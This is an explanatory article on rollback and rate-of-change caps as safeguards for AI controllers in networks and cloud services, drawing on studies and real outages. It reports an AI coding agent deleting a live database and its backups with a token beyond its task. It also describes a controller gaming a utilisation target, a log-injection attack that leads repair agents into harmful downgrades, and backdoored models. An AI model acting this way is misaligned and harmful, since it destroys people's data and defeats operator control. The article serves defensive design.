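# Automatic rollback and limits on the rate of change as safeguards for AI controllers

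## The two safeguards and how they work together

Automatic rollback and limits on the rate of change are safeguards for systems whose settings an AI program adjusts while they run, such as mobile networks, cloud services and cooling plants. A rollback returns the settings to an earlier saved configuration when monitoring shows that something has gone wrong. A limit on the rate of change, or cap, restricts how many changes the program may make in a given time. Both safeguards limit the harm from a bad decision but do not improve the program's decisions.

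### Controllers, proposals and commits

A controller is the program that decides which changes to make. For decades controllers followed rules written by engineers, for example to start another copy of a service when its processors run above 70% load. A learned controller uses a trained model instead. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its policy as a mapping from observations to actions, derived from historical, simulated or live experience. Some newer controllers are agents built on large language models, which read logs and call operational tools. An engineer can read a rule and work out in advance what it will do, but this is rarely possible with a trained model. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of putting AI in charge of a network.

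A controller works in a loop, whether or not it is learned. In the standard description, it monitors the system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it. The next measurements then include the effect of that change. This feedback distinguishes closed-loop control from open-loop automation, which runs a fixed procedure whatever the results. Feedback lets a controller correct its own mistakes, but it can also lead the controller to respond to the effects of one mistake by making another.

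Both safeguards depend on a boundary between planning and execution. A proposal is a change the controller asks for, and a commit applies that change to the live system. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. Between proposing and executing they place a "verification wall", a set of checks that no proposal can bypass. Before the wall, an agent can draft a configuration change but cannot apply it. A cap on the rate of change belongs at the wall, where it limits how many proposals get through, while rollback can undo changes that have already passed.

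The survey's conditions for operating controllers that commit changes continuously include automated rollback and a limit on how often the controller acts. The survey also found that the evidence is thinnest for these systems. Researchers have tested language-model agents fairly well at reading logs and diagnosing problems, but much less completely at changing configurations.

### How a controller degrades a system

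Oscillation is the simplest form of instability. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two controllers on a 5G cell with 51 blocks of radio capacity. A delay controller enlarged one service's share whenever that service became slow. An energy controller cut the cell's total budget whenever capacity stood idle. Each enlargement left capacity idle, so the energy controller cut the budget, which raised delays and caused the delay controller to enlarge the share again.

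Measurement lag makes this worse. If a controller acts every T seconds on measurements that lag by τ seconds, it keeps stepping in the same direction until its first step shows up in the data. It overshoots by at least the step size multiplied by τ/T, with τ/T rounded up to a whole number. With steps of 2 blocks, a lag of about 7 seconds and an action every 5 seconds, the overshoot is at least 4 blocks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added an arbiter that, among other checks, enforced a gap of 8 seconds, just longer than the lag, between changes to the same setting. The average swing in the budget fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4.

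The experiment supports the timing argument less firmly than those figures suggest. Of the arbiter's 548 rejections, 537 came from a check that the shares fitted within the budget, and only 11 came from the gap. No run had the energy controller working alone, although that controller moves the budget, so the comparison cannot show that the interaction caused all of the swing. The radio was simulated. Both controllers followed simple rules, which shows that oscillation can occur without a learned model.

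A learned model can also perform badly in conditions unlike its training. Sage is a learned program that decides how fast a computer sends data across a network. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki tested it on a fast connection that occasionally lost data (*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, 2026). Sage overreacted to the losses, slowed down sharply and carried 94% less traffic than BBR, a hand-designed alternative, under the same conditions. An automated search for the worst realistic cases found scenarios in which Sage and two other learned controllers lost between 43% and 64% of achievable performance. These figures indicate how badly such controllers can fail, but not how often they do.

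A simple rule is sometimes less safe than a learned controller. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained controllers to decide how many copies of a cloud service to run, then tested them on other patterns of demand. PPO, a widely used learning method, never missed its service targets on steady demand. On bursty demand it missed them in an average of 13.7 of 240 steps, compared with 30.0 for a well-tuned rule. On a sudden spike PPO averaged 19.1 missed steps and the rule 15.0, but PPO's results varied so much between training runs that this difference means little.

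Attackers can mislead AI controllers by feeding them false data. *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of data in open radio networks, describes compromised phones that report false measurements to a network's controllers. Such data can corrupt a model during training or distort its decisions at run time. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a run-time attack on AI agents that repair computer systems. An outsider with no special access could plant a plausible but false explanation in the system's logs, along with a harmful remedy such as a downgrade to software with a known security hole. The agent then chose the downgrade as an ordinary repair.

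The controller may also be compromised before the network operator installs it. Many operators can't afford to train their own, so they get pretrained models from outside vendors and public repositories. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) addresses the hidden backdoors these models can contain.

A controller with misaligned aims can cause harm without an attacker. The energy controller in the 5G experiment had a target for utilisation, which is capacity in use divided by the total budget. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that cutting the budget raises utilisation even though the network carries no more traffic. A controller that pursues such a target hard enough will damage the service while improving its score.

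Ideally, designers would prove in advance that a controller cannot do these things. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) explains that such proof is seldom possible in radio networks because control runs on several timescales at once, measurements are incomplete and conditions change at random. It recommends instead limiting the rate, size and scope of a controller's actions and damping rapid reversals.

### A framework that combines rollback with a cap

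*Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) combines the two safeguards in a framework for AI-run 5G and 6G networks. Several controllers vote on each change, and the votes of those that have performed well count for more. Fixed rules then block the winning proposal if it would, for example, overload a link.

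The mitigation starts when either the fixed rules reject a proposal or monitoring detects that the network has missed a service-level objective (a stated performance target, such as a maximum delay). The network then reverts to its last good state, and a cap restricts what the controller may do next.

Rolling back after a rejected proposal is odd, because the proposal never reached the network and the rollback replaces a configuration that may have been working well. A faulty or hostile controller could force repeated rollbacks by submitting changes that are sure to be rejected.

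The framework's algorithm has a numerical trigger as well. Mitigation begins when an estimate of reliability, R(t), falls below a moving threshold:

Threshold(t) = R_min + α(ℛ(t) − ℛ_req) − δ

R_min is the required reliability, 0.9999. ℛ(t) is a resilience index, roughly the share of normal performance that the network maintains through a disruption, and ℛ_req is its required value, 0.85. The designer chooses the weight α and the safety margin δ. Lizos and colleagues intend mitigation to start earlier as resilience declines, but with a positive α the formula delays it, because a lower ℛ(t) lowers the threshold that R(t) must reach. An implementation should therefore reverse the sign of α.

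The paper defines the last good state as the one active just before the latest approved change. This is easy to implement because the system only has to store one previous state, but it doesn't check whether that state was healthy, so the state may already contain the fault.

For the cap, the paper gives the condition

N_policies(t) ≤ λ_max

where N_policies(t) is the number of new policies the controller proposes during an interval t, and λ_max is the maximum. Once the controller exceeds it, the system rejects every further proposal until the rate comes back down. The count covers proposals, whether or not anything comes of them, so a controller that floods the system with requests shuts itself out. That is sensible against an attacker. It is harsher on a sound controller that suggests several alternatives and expects approval for one. The paper assigns no value to λ_max and no length to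 the interval, and both decide how much protection the cap gives.

Lizos and colleagues tested the whole framework in simulation, with attacks that combined false data or poisoned models with physical faults such as a cut fibre. They report these times:

| | AI framework | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the attack | 3 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Time to recover | 8 minutes | 45 minutes |

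They add that rollback kept service disruption under 50 milliseconds.

The framework is a useful design for combining the two safeguards, but these results are weak evidence of how well they work. Rollback and the cap ran alongside voting, fixed rules, rerouting and anomaly detection, and no run removed one of these to measure its effect. The baseline relied on staff to read logs and repair the network by hand, so much of the advantage may come from automation of any kind. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If rollback confines the disruption to 50 milliseconds, it is unclear what takes the other 8 minutes, unless the shorter figure covers only the switch between configurations. Attack detection is described as "sub-second" in the conclusion but takes 3 seconds in the results. Reliability is given as above 0.9999 for nearly the entire run in one passage and above 0.9 for up to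 4,000 seconds in another.

### The exposure window

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller shifts traffic among the 40 links of a network. Without intervention, it makes one change a minute, and each change moves at most 5% of the traffic. Monitoring takes 8 minutes to detect a harmful change, and the rollback takes another 2.

The exposure window is the time from committing a harmful change to the end of its rollback, here 8 + 2 = 10 minutes. The controller keeps running during that time and commits about 10 changes before the first bad one is reversed. Together, these changes can move at most 10 × 5% = 50% of the traffic. The controller reaches that limit if it keeps moving new traffic in the wrong direction, but stays well below it if it moves the same traffic back and forth.

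One way to measure the harm from a bad change is to multiply the share of traffic it misplaces by the minutes that traffic stays misplaced. A single bad change causes 5% × 10 minutes, or 50 percent-minutes, of harm. If all ten changes are bad, the earliest lasts 10 minutes and the latest 1, so the total is 5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 275 percent-minutes. The table compares two ways of reducing this worst case.

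| | Changes committed | Most traffic moved | Accumulated harm (percent-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change a minute, 10-minute window | 10 | 50% | 275 |
| One change every two minutes, 10-minute window | 5 | 25% | 150 |
| One change a minute, 5-minute window | 5 | 25% | 75 |

Slowing the controller and shortening the window reduce the peak equally, but shortening the window leaves half as much accumulated harm (75 percent-minutes, compared with 150 for slowing the controller) because it reduces both the number of bad changes and how long each one lasts.

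A cap on the rate of change is necessary even when rollback is fast. Most of the window is detection time, and some kinds of harm take 8 minutes to show however good the monitoring is. Until the harm shows, there is nothing to trigger a rollback, and only the cap limits how many more changes are made. Fewer changes also make rollback easier. With ten commits in the window, the operator must either work out which ones caused the harm or revert all ten, including the good ones.

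A cap without rollback slows the damage but does not reverse it. At one change every two minutes, a controller that is consistently wrong takes 20 minutes instead of 10 to misplace half the traffic, and after 40 minutes it may have misplaced all of it. The 45-minute manual recovery in the baseline of Lizos and colleagues would come too late. The cap does nothing against a single bad change, since the misplaced 5% stays where it is until something moves it back. A low cap can even prolong the damage, because the controller must wait before it can correct its own error. Rollback therefore limits how long harm lasts, and the cap limits how much accumulates in the meantime. How low to set the cap also depends on the value of the changes it would prevent.

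The example also shows that the framework is ambiguous about when the cap takes effect. Lizos and colleagues describe the cap as the second step of a mitigation that begins with a rejected proposal or a missed target. If the cap takes effect only then, eight changes in the example go through before it applies. To provide protection during the exposure window, a cap has to be in force all the time, including when everything looks healthy.

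Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, directly measured how much the length of the window matters. He trained 150 controllers of varying quality for a simplified radio cell, switched each one on just as conditions changed, and measured how far service fell short afterwards. Rollback in his test meant replacing the new controller with a trusted older one, a broader step than restoring a configuration. The average shortfall was 47.02 units without rollback and 20.53 with immediate rollback. When the same command took effect five control steps late, the shortfall was 46.29, so nearly all the benefit was lost.

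In Kumar's cell, a rollback that worked perfectly but arrived five steps late was little better than no rollback. Unlike the larger framework's simulation, this test varied only the delay, so the loss is clearly due to lateness. The steps don't correspond to a particular number of seconds, and a real network might tolerate more or fewer of them.

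## Which actions can be undone

A rollback can only restore state the system has saved or reverse actions it has a way to undo. Operators who plan to rely on rollback should therefore first list every action the controller can take and work out what, if anything, would undo it.

### Four classes of action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort AI agents' actions by their effect on the outside world. They studied agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task, but the question of which actions can be undone also arises when a controller has done harm. They treat the agent's memory separately because software can always cut it back to an earlier point.

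In the table, exec(a) is the effect of action a on the state of the world, id is an effect that leaves the state unchanged, and ∘ means "after".

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | exec(a) = id | Reading a file | None |
| Exact inverse | Some action a⁻¹ satisfies exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id | Setting a flag, then clearing it | Usually small |
| Compensable | No inverse exists, but another action leaves an acceptable state | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee | Always above zero |
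| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data | No acceptable price |

The first definition follows Zhai and colleagues' verbal definition, that such actions leave the world unmodified, rather than their formula. They call these actions idempotent and write exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), meaning that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That condition is too weak. Setting a link's share of traffic to 20% satisfies it, because repeating the command does nothing, but the first command still changes the network.

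The same command shows why undoing an action often requires saved information. After the controller sets the share to 20%, the network looks the same whether the earlier share was 10% or 30%, so the new state doesn't reveal the value to restore. If the system records the old value first, it can reverse the command exactly. Moving 5% of the traffic from one link to another is easier to reverse, since the opposite move works without knowing the original shares.

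Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the losses in the last two rows once the agent has acted. The proof adds little, because the result follows directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that even a more capable model cannot unsend a message. Engineers can reduce these losses only by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancel command or postponing irreversible steps.

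The paper also scores a task by ρ, the fraction of available tools that fall in the first two classes. It claims that an agent taking n actions will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ)n that fall outside those classes. This holds only if the agent uses the other tools at least in proportion to their number. A traffic controller with eight of its ten tools in the first two classes has a ρ of 0.8, which predicts at least 20 actions outside those classes in every 100. In practice, it might move traffic every minute and use one of the other two tools once a month.

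### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, the firm's hosting provider, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. According to his account, which PC Gamer quotes, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and used an unrelated access token that allowed any operation in Railway's API.

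An inventory based on the agent's assigned task would have missed this action, since nobody had asked the agent to touch live storage. The inventory has to cover everything the controller could do with its own credentials and any others it could find. Railway later confirmed in a notice that the agent found the token on a developer's machine.

Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on how the command was sent. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account that a volume deleted from the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", as Tom's Hardware quotes the company. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API, a change to the tool that made an irreversible action reversible for a limited time.

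Backups should have made the deletion reversible, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that they were on the same volume as the live data, so the deletion destroyed them too. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but it did get the data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway kept separate disaster backups, and that both companies' chiefs said the recovery took under 30 minutes once they were in contact. Those copies survived because the agent's token could not reach them. Any saved state that a rollback depends on must likewise be kept out of the controller's reach.

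### Compensating actions

Compensation comes from database design. A database transaction normally either completes or leaves no trace. To guarantee this, the database may lock the records it uses until the transaction ends, so a job lasting hours could keep other users waiting for those records. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each transaction commits as soon as it finishes and has a matching compensating transaction that reverses its effects. For example, if a system books a flight and a hotel for a trip but then finds no car available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

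Cancelling a flight booking has an acceptable result, but it does not restore exactly what was there before. While the booking stood, another traveller may have found the flight full and gone elsewhere, and the cancellation does not bring that customer back. The airline may also keep a fee.

SagaLLM, a 2025 system, adapts sagas for teams of language-model agents. It prepares compensating actions when it builds a plan and runs them if a step fails. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that SagaLLM assumes every step has a compensation and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state. These assumptions fail when an action has irreversible effects. The model also generates the recovery logic, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes, so a model error can affect the remedy as well as the original action. If a controller has a fixed list of actions,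 engineers can write and test each compensation beforehand.

### Actions repeated after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can make it repeat something it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes at a later step. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment. The bank still has a record of the payment, but the agent doesn't and pays Bob again.

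Banks and other online services use reference numbers to guard against duplicate requests. When a conventional program resends a request, it uses the same number, so the bank recognises the duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh and may generate a new number, so the second payment looks like a separate one. Turning off deliberate randomness in the model does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

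In a test by Zheng and colleagues with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They used one model and placed the restore point just before the payment, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in normal use.

A lost confirmation can cause the same error without any restore. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a server complete an action and then dropping its reply. Agents that simply retried the request duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Attaching a fixed identifier to each request eliminated duplicates on the three tasks where the server checked it. Across all twelve tasks, the rate fell only to 45% because many of the servers ignored the identifier. The main study used two small open models, but larger models do not seem to avoid the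 problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which frontier models duplicated writes in 56% to 74% of episodes.

To keep a restored agent from repeating outside actions, the record of those actions should be stored where a rollback cannot erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose, but had not built, a log that compares each request after a restore with earlier ones and returns the recorded result if the agent is requesting the same thing again. A rollback may also give the agent back a single-use approval that it has already used, so the service that accepts the approval should record its use.

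Operators can't assume that agent software will handle any of this. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures an outside action happens exactly once. Research on the problem is also limited. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agent memory and state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or what it costs.

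The figure of 27 is an estimate. In a check on part of the collection, two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines works that revert an agent's memory, back out of an unfinished task or reverse effects on outside systems. Reversing outside effects matters most for a controller, but only some of the counted works offer it.

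### Heat, stored energy and wear

The full state of a physical system consists of the settings c, which a controller can write directly, and physical quantities x, such as temperature, which change over time at a rate that depends on both c and x. Rollback returns c to its old value at once, but x continues from wherever the bad settings left it.

Suppose a controller cuts the cooling to a computer room, and the new settings would eventually warm it by 15°C. The room has a time constant of 20 minutes, meaning it gets about 63% of the way to a new steady temperature in that time. If rollback restores the old settings after 10 minutes, the room is 15 × (1 − e^(−10/20)) = 5.9°C too warm. The excess then shrinks by the factor e^(−t/20) in the t minutes after rollback, taking about 35 minutes to fall below 1°C.

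Multiplying excess temperature by time gives 32 degree-minutes of overheating before the rollback finishes and 118 afterwards. Nearly four-fifths of the overheating therefore comes after the exposure window closes. Cooling the room harder than the saved settings require would shorten the recovery, but that is a compensating action and needs its own limits.

Actions that use stored energy also need compensation. If a controller wrongly drains 100 kWh from a battery, restoring the old discharge setting stops the drain but doesn't refill the battery. If 10% of the energy put in is lost over a full cycle of charging and discharging, replacing the 100 kWh takes about 111 kWh.

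Wear cannot be reversed without replacing parts. Each start shortens a large compressor's working life, so a rollback that restarts the machine adds to the wear. Only a cap on the number of starts limits this kind of harm.

### Checking for an inverse before acting

A system can look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Kang and colleagues built a safeguard called POLAR that does this for AI agents in customer service. A person first records what reverses each tool's effects. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the sequence's score to 0. The version they tested refused any action scoring below 0.80.

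POLAR also has a category for inverses that work only under a stated condition. Railway's delayed deletion would belong there, because it can be undone only within 48 hours. A controller that relies on a time-limited inverse has to detect the harm before the time runs out.

Kang and colleagues tested six models in three simulated settings, and the safeguard raised average task scores in eight of the 18 combinations. Four models improved on airline bookings, but five did worse on retail orders, where legitimate requests often involve changes that are hard to reverse. The scores measured completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented. They suggest that refusing every action without a good inverse keeps agents from completing legitimate tasks, and that sending some of those actions to a person may work better.

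Suppose an inventory of the credentials held by the 40-link network's controller finds eight possible actions. Those that change nothing can run automatically. Those with an inverse can too, once the system has saved that inverse where the controller can't reach it. The rest need human approval, although the operator could approve some in advance, such as rentals below a fixed monthly cost.

Reversible actions still need a cap because a series of 5% traffic moves can misplace half the network's traffic before the first rollback finishes, as calculated earlier. Even a perfect rollback can't undo the delays and data loss that customers have already suffered, so "exact inverse" in the table refers only to the network's settings.

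| Action | Class | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read link loads and delays | Changes nothing | Automatic |
| Move up to 5% of traffic between links | Exact inverse | Saved inverse first |
| Replace a router's forwarding rules | Exact inverse if the system saves the old rules | Saved inverse first |
| Switch off an idle link | Exact inverse while the controller can still reach the equipment | Saved inverse first; human approval if the controller's own connection uses the link |
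| Rent capacity from another carrier | Compensable: cancel and pay a fee | Human approval |
| Send customers a fault notice | Compensable: send a correction | Human approval |
| Restart a router | Irreversible: active connections drop | Human approval |
| Delete saved configurations | Irreversible unless a separate copy exists or deletion is delayed | Human approval |

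## Saving a state that is known to be good

How well a rollback works depends on the configuration it restores. In the 40-link network, the controller mainly adjusts the share of traffic each link carries. The saved state has to include more than these 40 shares, because shares that work well with one version of the routers' software or at one time of day can work badly with another version or at another time.

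### What to save and where to keep it

For an AI agent, the settings include the controls on the agent itself. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool permissions and the thresholds for passing a decision to a person. AWS advises teams to store every version with its author, a description of the change and a reference to its test results.

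The saved state should also identify the software and the model that ran with those settings. If a retrained model caused the harm, restoring only the traffic shares leaves that model in control, and it may make the same bad change again within a minute.

If the controller's memory still contains the false measurement behind a harmful change, the controller may make the same decision again after a rollback. The system should therefore save the memory along with the settings. The rollback leaves only the log of outside actions unchanged, so that the restored controller doesn't repeat those actions.

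External conditions are easy to overlook. Suppose the controller switches off ten idle links at 3 a.m. and the system saves that configuration. Restoring it at 9 a.m. would force the morning's traffic onto the remaining 30 links. If the saved state includes the range of traffic it can handle and a list of the equipment that must be working, the rollback software can check both against current conditions before restoring anything.

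*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes similar records for AI network managers. The records would include the policy and model versions behind each plan, the age of the measurements it used, and confirmation that the network applied each change. Without that confirmation, the saved file shows only the settings the controller tried to apply. If two routers never applied them, the file doesn't match the configuration that passed the health test.

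Saving all of this takes storage and bandwidth. Erman and colleagues suggest always keeping authorisations, commits and their effects, and adding detail only when warning signs such as repeated retries appear. They have not yet tested whether this saves much space or preserves enough to recover from a failure.

The PocketOS deletion showed that the controller should have no write access to the saved states. A separate process, with its own credentials, can read the live configuration, test it and add it to the store without overwriting older versions. Staff need a way to edit the store in an emergency, but their edits should go through the same checks.

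Keeping a copy close to the equipment that will need it also helps. The copy may be out of date, but the equipment can load it even when the central store is unavailable. On 30 September 2026, an overloaded central service left some Azure ExpressRoute gateways, which connect companies' own networks to Microsoft's cloud, unable to fetch their configurations after a restart. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded their last known good configurations from local storage and reconnected.

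### "Previous" and "known good"

The framework of Lizos and colleagues saves whatever configuration was running before the latest approved change. AWS warns against this because that configuration may be only an hour old and unproven. It recommends restoring a baseline that the team has explicitly designated as good. This designation means the configuration has passed some test, so it can be no more reliable than that test.

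From Windows NT to Windows 7, a startup option called Last Known Good Configuration restored the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, to its state at the last successful logon. O'Reilly's *Task 10.2* explains the reasoning that a computer able to start and authenticate its user must have had a good configuration. According to *Troubleshooting by Using the Last Known Good Configuration*, the saved copy became identical to the current settings as soon as the user logged on. If a new driver crashed the computer ten minutes later, the faulty settings were already in the saved copy. Professor Messer's *Last-last known good configuration* advises users who have made a significant change to wait at the login prompt until all drivers and services have loaded, which is a soak time that the user has to enforce by hand.

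### The Azure Front Door outages

In October 2025 a much larger system, Azure Front Door, failed in the same way. It carries internet traffic to customers' websites and applications through more than 200 locations worldwide. When a customer changes a setting, one part of the service translates the change into data for the servers. A protection system then releases that data in stages, checking the servers' health at each stage before moving on. After a successful rollout, the system updates its last known good snapshot, which it keeps for automatic rollback. No AI controller was involved in the outages, but a controller's commits could pass through the same kind of pipeline.

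On 7 October a software defect produced faulty data from a customer's change, and the protection system blocked it. Two days later, staff tried to clear the blocked data by hand, but their clean-up bypassed the protection system, as Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) acknowledge in *Azure Front Door*. The data reached live servers, triggered a hidden bug and crashed them. The clean-up began at 07:30 UTC and customers felt the effects from 07:50, according to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). Microsoft's preliminary review, as copied into Boltrics' *Intermittent issues in Business Central and scanning*, gives peak failure rates of about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe. Availability recovered by 12:50, and response times by 16:00.

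On 29 October the faulty data passed every check in the protection system. The times below come from Microsoft's final review, available in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Valid customer changes, made across two software versions, produce incompatible data |
| 15:36 | The data reaches a pre-production stage, where servers stay healthy |
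| 15:39 | The data has reached most sites |
| 15:41 | Pre-production servers start to crash |
| 15:43 | The protection system stops all configuration changes |
| 15:45 | Crashes have spread to sites worldwide |
| 17:10 | Staff start editing the last known good snapshot by hand |
| 17:40 | Staff start deploying the edited snapshot |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

Each server loaded the new configuration, reported success and only then freed the memory that the old configuration had used. A bug in this last step crashed the process that managed the server's traffic, about five minutes after the data arrived. The protection system waited only about one minute between stages, which was too short to detect the crash. With a six-minute wait after the pre-production stage, it would have detected the crash before the data reached any customer.

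Because the rollout had appeared to succeed, the system had also saved the faulty data in its last known good snapshot. An automatic rollback would have restored the fault. Microsoft decided against restoring older snapshots as well, citing system stability. Doing so would also have erased every legitimate customer change made since they were saved. Staff instead removed the faulty data from the latest snapshot and began deploying the corrected version two hours after the first crashes.

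Reloading the configurations took even longer. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Azure Front Door*, that each server kept a local cache of customer configurations in a form it could load directly. With the cache, a server needed about an hour to recover. But a defect in the recovery process invalidated the cache, so the servers had to fetch and translate hundreds of thousands of configurations again, which took about 4.5 hours. The saved state therefore has to survive the crash in a form that the system can load quickly.

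### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes while it installed new safeguards, and fully lifted the block on 5 November. The most direct repair was to make processing synchronous, so a server now finishes all work on a configuration before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues report that faults from incompatible data now appear within 10 seconds at each stage.

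Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them. Worldwide rollout took 5 to 10 minutes before the outages and about 45 minutes afterwards.

Another repair added an isolated process, called Food Taster, to every server. It handles no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first. The processes that carry traffic load the configuration only if Food Taster succeeds. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave it a deliberately faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed as intended, the update stopped within about 5 seconds and customers' traffic continued. An isolated process is a good test for faults that appear when a configuration loads, but it cannot reveal faults that appear only under traffic.

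Finally, Microsoft made the saved state easier to use. Staff can now return to any earlier snapshot with one click. If one customer's cached configuration is faulty, the server discards only that one. Both changes would have helped on 29 October, when staff had to remove the faulty configurations from a snapshot covering all customers.

With these safeguards in place, Microsoft had cut the rollout time to about 20 minutes by March 2026, still at least twice as long as before the outages. A change submitted while an earlier one is rolling out starts only after that one finishes, so two in quick succession take about 40 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*.

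### Choosing the soak time

The fault on 29 October took five minutes to surface, but operators can't know the delay of the next one. A simple model assumes that a hidden fault is equally likely to surface in any minute, however long it has already stayed hidden. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m, the share of faults still hidden after a soak of length s is

e^(−s/m)

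The table uses a mean of 2 hours. It also shows the drawback of waiting in the 40-link network, where the controller makes one change a minute. The newest state that has completed its soak is at least as old as the soak period, so rolling back to it discards every change made since that state was saved.

| Soak time | Faults still hidden | Changes a rollback discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 1 |
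| 10 minutes | 92% | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 69% | 45 |
| 2 hours | 37% | 120 |
| 6 hours | 5% | 360 |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 720 |

Suppose 2% of the configurations that enter the soak contain a hidden fault. About 1.8% of those that pass a 10-minute soak still contain one, compared with 0.1% of those that pass a 6-hour soak. The 10-minute soak may catch obvious failures, but it barely improves the odds that the saved state is free of slow ones.

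The formula depends only on the ratio of s to m, so making faults surface sooner works as well as waiting longer. If full processing and a replay of recorded peak traffic cut the mean delay from 2 hours to 2 minutes, a 10-minute soak would leave only 0.7% of faults hidden. Microsoft's synchronous processing also makes faults surface sooner. It discards no recent changes, but it requires engineering work and computing time.

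Different kinds of change can have different soak times. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new Front Door software and more than 12 hours to release updates to shared security data. Customers expect their own changes to take effect within minutes, so those had the shortest soak times. Both October outages came from customers' changes.

Some real faults do not follow the exponential model because they depend on particular conditions rather than time. In December 2025 Microsoft changed the database settings of a service that grants staff temporary administrator rights. The December entries in Microsoft's *Azure status history* describe a rollout that passed every health check and reached a group of busy servers at 22:08 UTC on Friday 19 December. Customers saw the first failures at 08:05 on Monday, 58 hours later, after the extra work per request had used up the available database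 connections. A 6-hour soak on Friday night would have missed the fault. The timing suggests a soak should include a normal working peak, however many hours that takes.

The mean delay is also hard to estimate. Engineers find it easiest to trace a failure to a change made minutes earlier, so incident records probably include too few long delays. In the December case, engineers began the rollback that fixed the problem before they had connected the failures to the change. An operator who calculates m from such records will tend to choose too short a soak.

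If the controller makes one change a minute, no configuration of the 40-link network runs unchanged for 6 hours. The operator could pause the controller for each soak, but would lose the adjustments it would have made. Alternatively, the system could save a candidate every hour while the controller keeps running, and promote it to known good 6 hours later if the network has stayed healthy. This test is weaker because the controller may replace a faulty setting after 20 minutes, before the fault surfaces, and the system would then promote a candidate that still contains it. Loading each candidate on an isolated copy of the network would catch some of these faults, but would require extra equipment.

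### How a saved state drifts

Even a long soak can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the system promotes a configuration if the network performs no more than 2% worse than it did with the last saved state. Some tolerance is necessary because measurements vary from hour to hour. The controller now makes a series of changes, each of which lowers performance by 1%. Every configuration passes and becomes the standard for the next one. After twenty steps, performance is

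0.99²⁰ = 0.818

of its original level, or 18% worse. No single step fails the test, and a rollback restores a state that is almost as bad as the current one. Drift needs no attacker, although one could cause it deliberately by keeping each step small. It can happen whenever a controller improves something it measures, such as energy use, at a small cost to something else.

Keeping several generations of saved states lets the operator return to an earlier one, but their spacing matters. The five most recent states in this example are steps 16 to 20, and even the oldest is 15% worse than the original. If the system instead keeps five states from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps back, the oldest is step 4, which is only 4% worse.

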